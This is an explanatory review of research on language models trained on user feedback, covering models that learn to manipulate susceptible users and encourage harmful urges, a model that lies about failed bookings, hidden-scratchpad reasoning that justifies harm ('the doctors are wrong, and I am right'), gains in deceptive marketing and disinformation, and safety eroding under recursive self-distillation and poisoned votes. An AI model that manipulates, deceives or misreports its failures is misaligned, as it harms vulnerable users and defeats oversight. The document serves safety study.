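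The comparison slightly favours the classifiers, because they had labelled examples to learn from and the judges did not include the strongest models of late 2026. When Jiang and colleagues left one of the four kinds of circumstance out of the training data, the classifiers' AUC on that kind was 73%, compared with 84% for classifiers trained on the same amount of data about all four. This weakness matters because a model learning from approval can arrive at a tactic missing from the filter's training examples.

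### Why standard tests missed the harm

Williams and colleagues ran their trained models through two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. Scores often barely changed, even for models trained entirely on susceptible users. When 2% of users were susceptible, the therapy model's scores matched those of the original Llama. The model trained with added safety data scored better than before but still encouraged harmful urges, so a developer who relied on the scores would have concluded that the safety data had worked.

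The tests contain none of the clues that trigger the behaviour. One sycophancy test, for example, checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question after the user suggests a wrong one. One improvement would be to add a susceptible user's notes to each test question. In the discussion below the blog post, the researchers expected this to reveal much more sycophancy and toxicity. They thought a company could feasibly run short tests with each user's stored memory, but some harmful behaviour would still go undetected.

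The behaviour carried over easily to new topics within a setting and sometimes to a different setting. For instance, a model trained to give risky advice also lied about failed bookings. Tests outside the training settings can therefore find the problem if they give the model a similar opportunity.

Reading the model's reasoning was of limited help in detecting manipulation. The researchers asked a therapy model to think on a hidden scratchpad before answering, which it hadn't done in training. It almost always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user. When told that thousands of doctors were certain a drug would kill the user, it reasoned that "the doctors are wrong, and I am right". Some notes openly mentioned manipulating the user, but many would read as sincere concern to someone who didn't know the facts. The researchers also used extreme instructions that repeatedly told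 the model to explain every motive, so a model's usual reasoning might look different.

### How well the results apply to real users

The simulated users make manipulation easier to learn than it would be in a live product. They rate every answer, their tastes never change, and the susceptible ones reliably approve of harmful answers. The booking tool fails in every conversation. In the advice setting, users who take the risky step have a good time and then rate the chatbot more highly, which Williams and colleagues call unrealistic. They say they aimed to show that manipulation can emerge, not to estimate how often it would.

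Harmful behaviour also rose sharply in three Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, but all the models tested are old and small by the standards of late 2026. Simply fine-tuning on the highest-rated conversations, instead of using KTO, gave similar results, though more slowly and less reliably. Longer conversations, of up to ten exchanges, made training unstable and did not produce noticeably more harm, so the experiments provide little evidence about manipulation that develops over weeks.

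Some real users may reward harmful answers. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) showed people manipulative chatbot behaviour and found that some reacted with anger or distrust, while others liked the validation or thought the behaviour was fun. *Who's in Charge?* found high ratings for potentially disempowering conversations, as well as signs of severe vulnerability in about 1 in 300 interactions. That rate is not an estimate of how many users are susceptible, because many vulnerable people would not reward harmful advice, but it suggests that a large service will have many users whom a model could learn to exploit.

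Williams and colleagues also note that some of the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm involved companion apps known to learn from user feedback, including Chai. This is worrying, but companion apps also attract lonely users and ran on weak models at the time, and either fact could explain the cases even if training on feedback had no effect.

The paper relied on another study for evidence from real people, which found that human judges became easier to fool after a model had trained on human feedback, even though its answers were no more accurate. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, later found major bugs in that study's code that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. They fixed the bugs, repeated one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims.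 Their critique doesn't affect the simulation results, but it removes much of the human evidence supporting them. Carroll had also co-written the paper on targeted manipulation. Chandna and colleagues still accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead.

The closest thing to a replication is *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), in which a separate group trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users.

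| Simulated audience | Gain | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Voters | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation |
| Social media users | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation |

The models became less honest despite instructions to stay truthful. The last figure means almost three times as much disinformation as before, which could still be a small amount if there was little to begin with. These audiences were also language models, so the agreement between the two studies makes it less likely that one team's scripts produced the effect, but it is not new evidence about people.

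Newer models may start out safer. When given an openly stated sales goal, 12 of the 15 models that Jiang and colleagues tested made more use of a customer's distress or money worries, but GPT-6.1-sol promoted the operator's choice in at most 2.1% of its replies, whatever the instructions. This is encouraging, but training may still change a model that ignores harmful instructions. Llama 3 also behaved well in most of these settings until training changed it.

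If some users reliably approve of harmful answers and the model can tell who they are, training on approval will tend to make the model exploit them. The simulations establish this fairly well, but they can't show how often real thumbs-up and thumbs-down data meets both conditions. A developer could only find out by checking how its models treat different kinds of users after each round of training.

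### Drift under friendly feedback

In an October 2026 study, simulated users accepted refusals and never asked for anything harmful, but the model still became unsafe. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, used a method much like the one in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, with the same model as both teacher and student. The teacher sees the prompt *x* and the feedback *f*, while the student sees only the prompt. For an answer *y*, training reduces

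$$L = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,f,y_{<t})\big)$$

This is the gap between the student's and the teacher's predictions for each token, given the tokens before it (*y* with the subscript < *t*). The process is recursive because the student and teacher are the same model, so each update also changes the teacher.

The researchers trained Qwen3 14B on 20 harmful requests, all of which it initially refused or answered safely. A smaller model played the user, with either an enthusiastic or a practical personality. In one version, the user praised the answer after reading it, saying, for example, "I appreciate the clear and firm response". In the other, the user asked beforehand for something harmless, such as a clear explanation, and said refusals were welcome. For comparison, the researchers replaced the user with a fixed phrase.

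They then tested the model on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests that included none of the 20. Before training, the model complied with 31% of the SORRY-Bench requests.

| Feedback | Compliance after training |
|---|---|
| Simulated user praises the answer | Up to 55% |
| Simulated user states a preference beforehand | Up to 64% |
| "I like owls", after the answer | 73% |
| "Excellent", before the answer | 97% |

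A second safety test gave similar results, and the harmfulness score rose from about 11% to as much as 41% with simulated users. In the runs with fixed phrases, the models kept their skills in school mathematics and following instructions, so general tests of ability would not have revealed the change.

The owl results show that approval was not the cause, at least not in the way it was in the experiments of Williams and colleagues. No one rewarded the model for being harmful. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that any extra text slightly changes how an answer is likely to begin, and that repeated training amplifies the change. The trained model differed from the original mostly in the first few tokens of its answers. Earlier research had found that safety training also has most of its effect on those tokens. Once a model begins an answer with something other than a refusal, it tends to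 continue without refusing.

In an invented example, the log-odds that a model starts with a refusal are 5, a probability of 99.3%, and the feedback lowers them by 0.2. A student that copies a fixed teacher ends at 4.8, or 99.2%, and stays there. If each student becomes the next teacher and the feedback has the same effect every round, the log-odds fall to −1 after 30 rounds, and the model starts with a refusal 27% of the time.

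Two controls fit this account. Compliance did not rise when the original model remained the teacher throughout, and fine-tuning on the initial safe answers slightly lowered it. The phrase "Do not help with my request" also did not make the model less safe, presumably because it made refusals more likely at the start. The effect grew with model size. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, became slightly safer, while compliance in the 32-billion-parameter model rose by 64 percentage points. Larger models respond more strongly to added context, which would make each step bigger. The researchers present this account as a hypothesis, and they don't yet know which kinds of feedback cause the drift.

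The figures are close to the worst case. For each set-up, the team reported the point in training at which the model was most harmful, excluding versions that had begun to produce nonsense. They also trained repeatedly on the same 20 dangerous requests. Random harmless prompts did not cause the problem, although specially selected ones did. The simulated user could only praise, so it also praised harmful answers once the model began to give them, whereas real users would sometimes object.

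Still, a company could easily create similar conditions by repeatedly updating a model on friendly conversations. Keeping the teacher fixed would prevent the drift seen here, but the teacher would never improve. A developer who wants it to improve could instead test refusals every few rounds and go back to an earlier version if they weaken. Checking the feedback for signs of harmful intent would not help, because the feedback contained none.

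### Votes cast in bad faith

Some users may also try to mislead a model. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that a small number of malicious votes from ordinary users can plant false content in a model trained on feedback.

A developer therefore shouldn't give every vote equal weight. If ten people each reject a false claim once and one account approves it 40 times, a simple count shows 80% approval. Counting each account once reduces that to 9%. Someone with many accounts could get around this limit, so votes on factual answers should count for little until unrelated users agree, and a separate fact check should be able to overrule them. These rules can also discount correct votes, because it is hard to distinguish a lone honest expert on an obscure subject from a troublemaker.

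Limits on each account don't help with the susceptible users in the therapy experiments. Those users vote sincerely, and if there are many of them, one vote each is enough to affect what the model learns.
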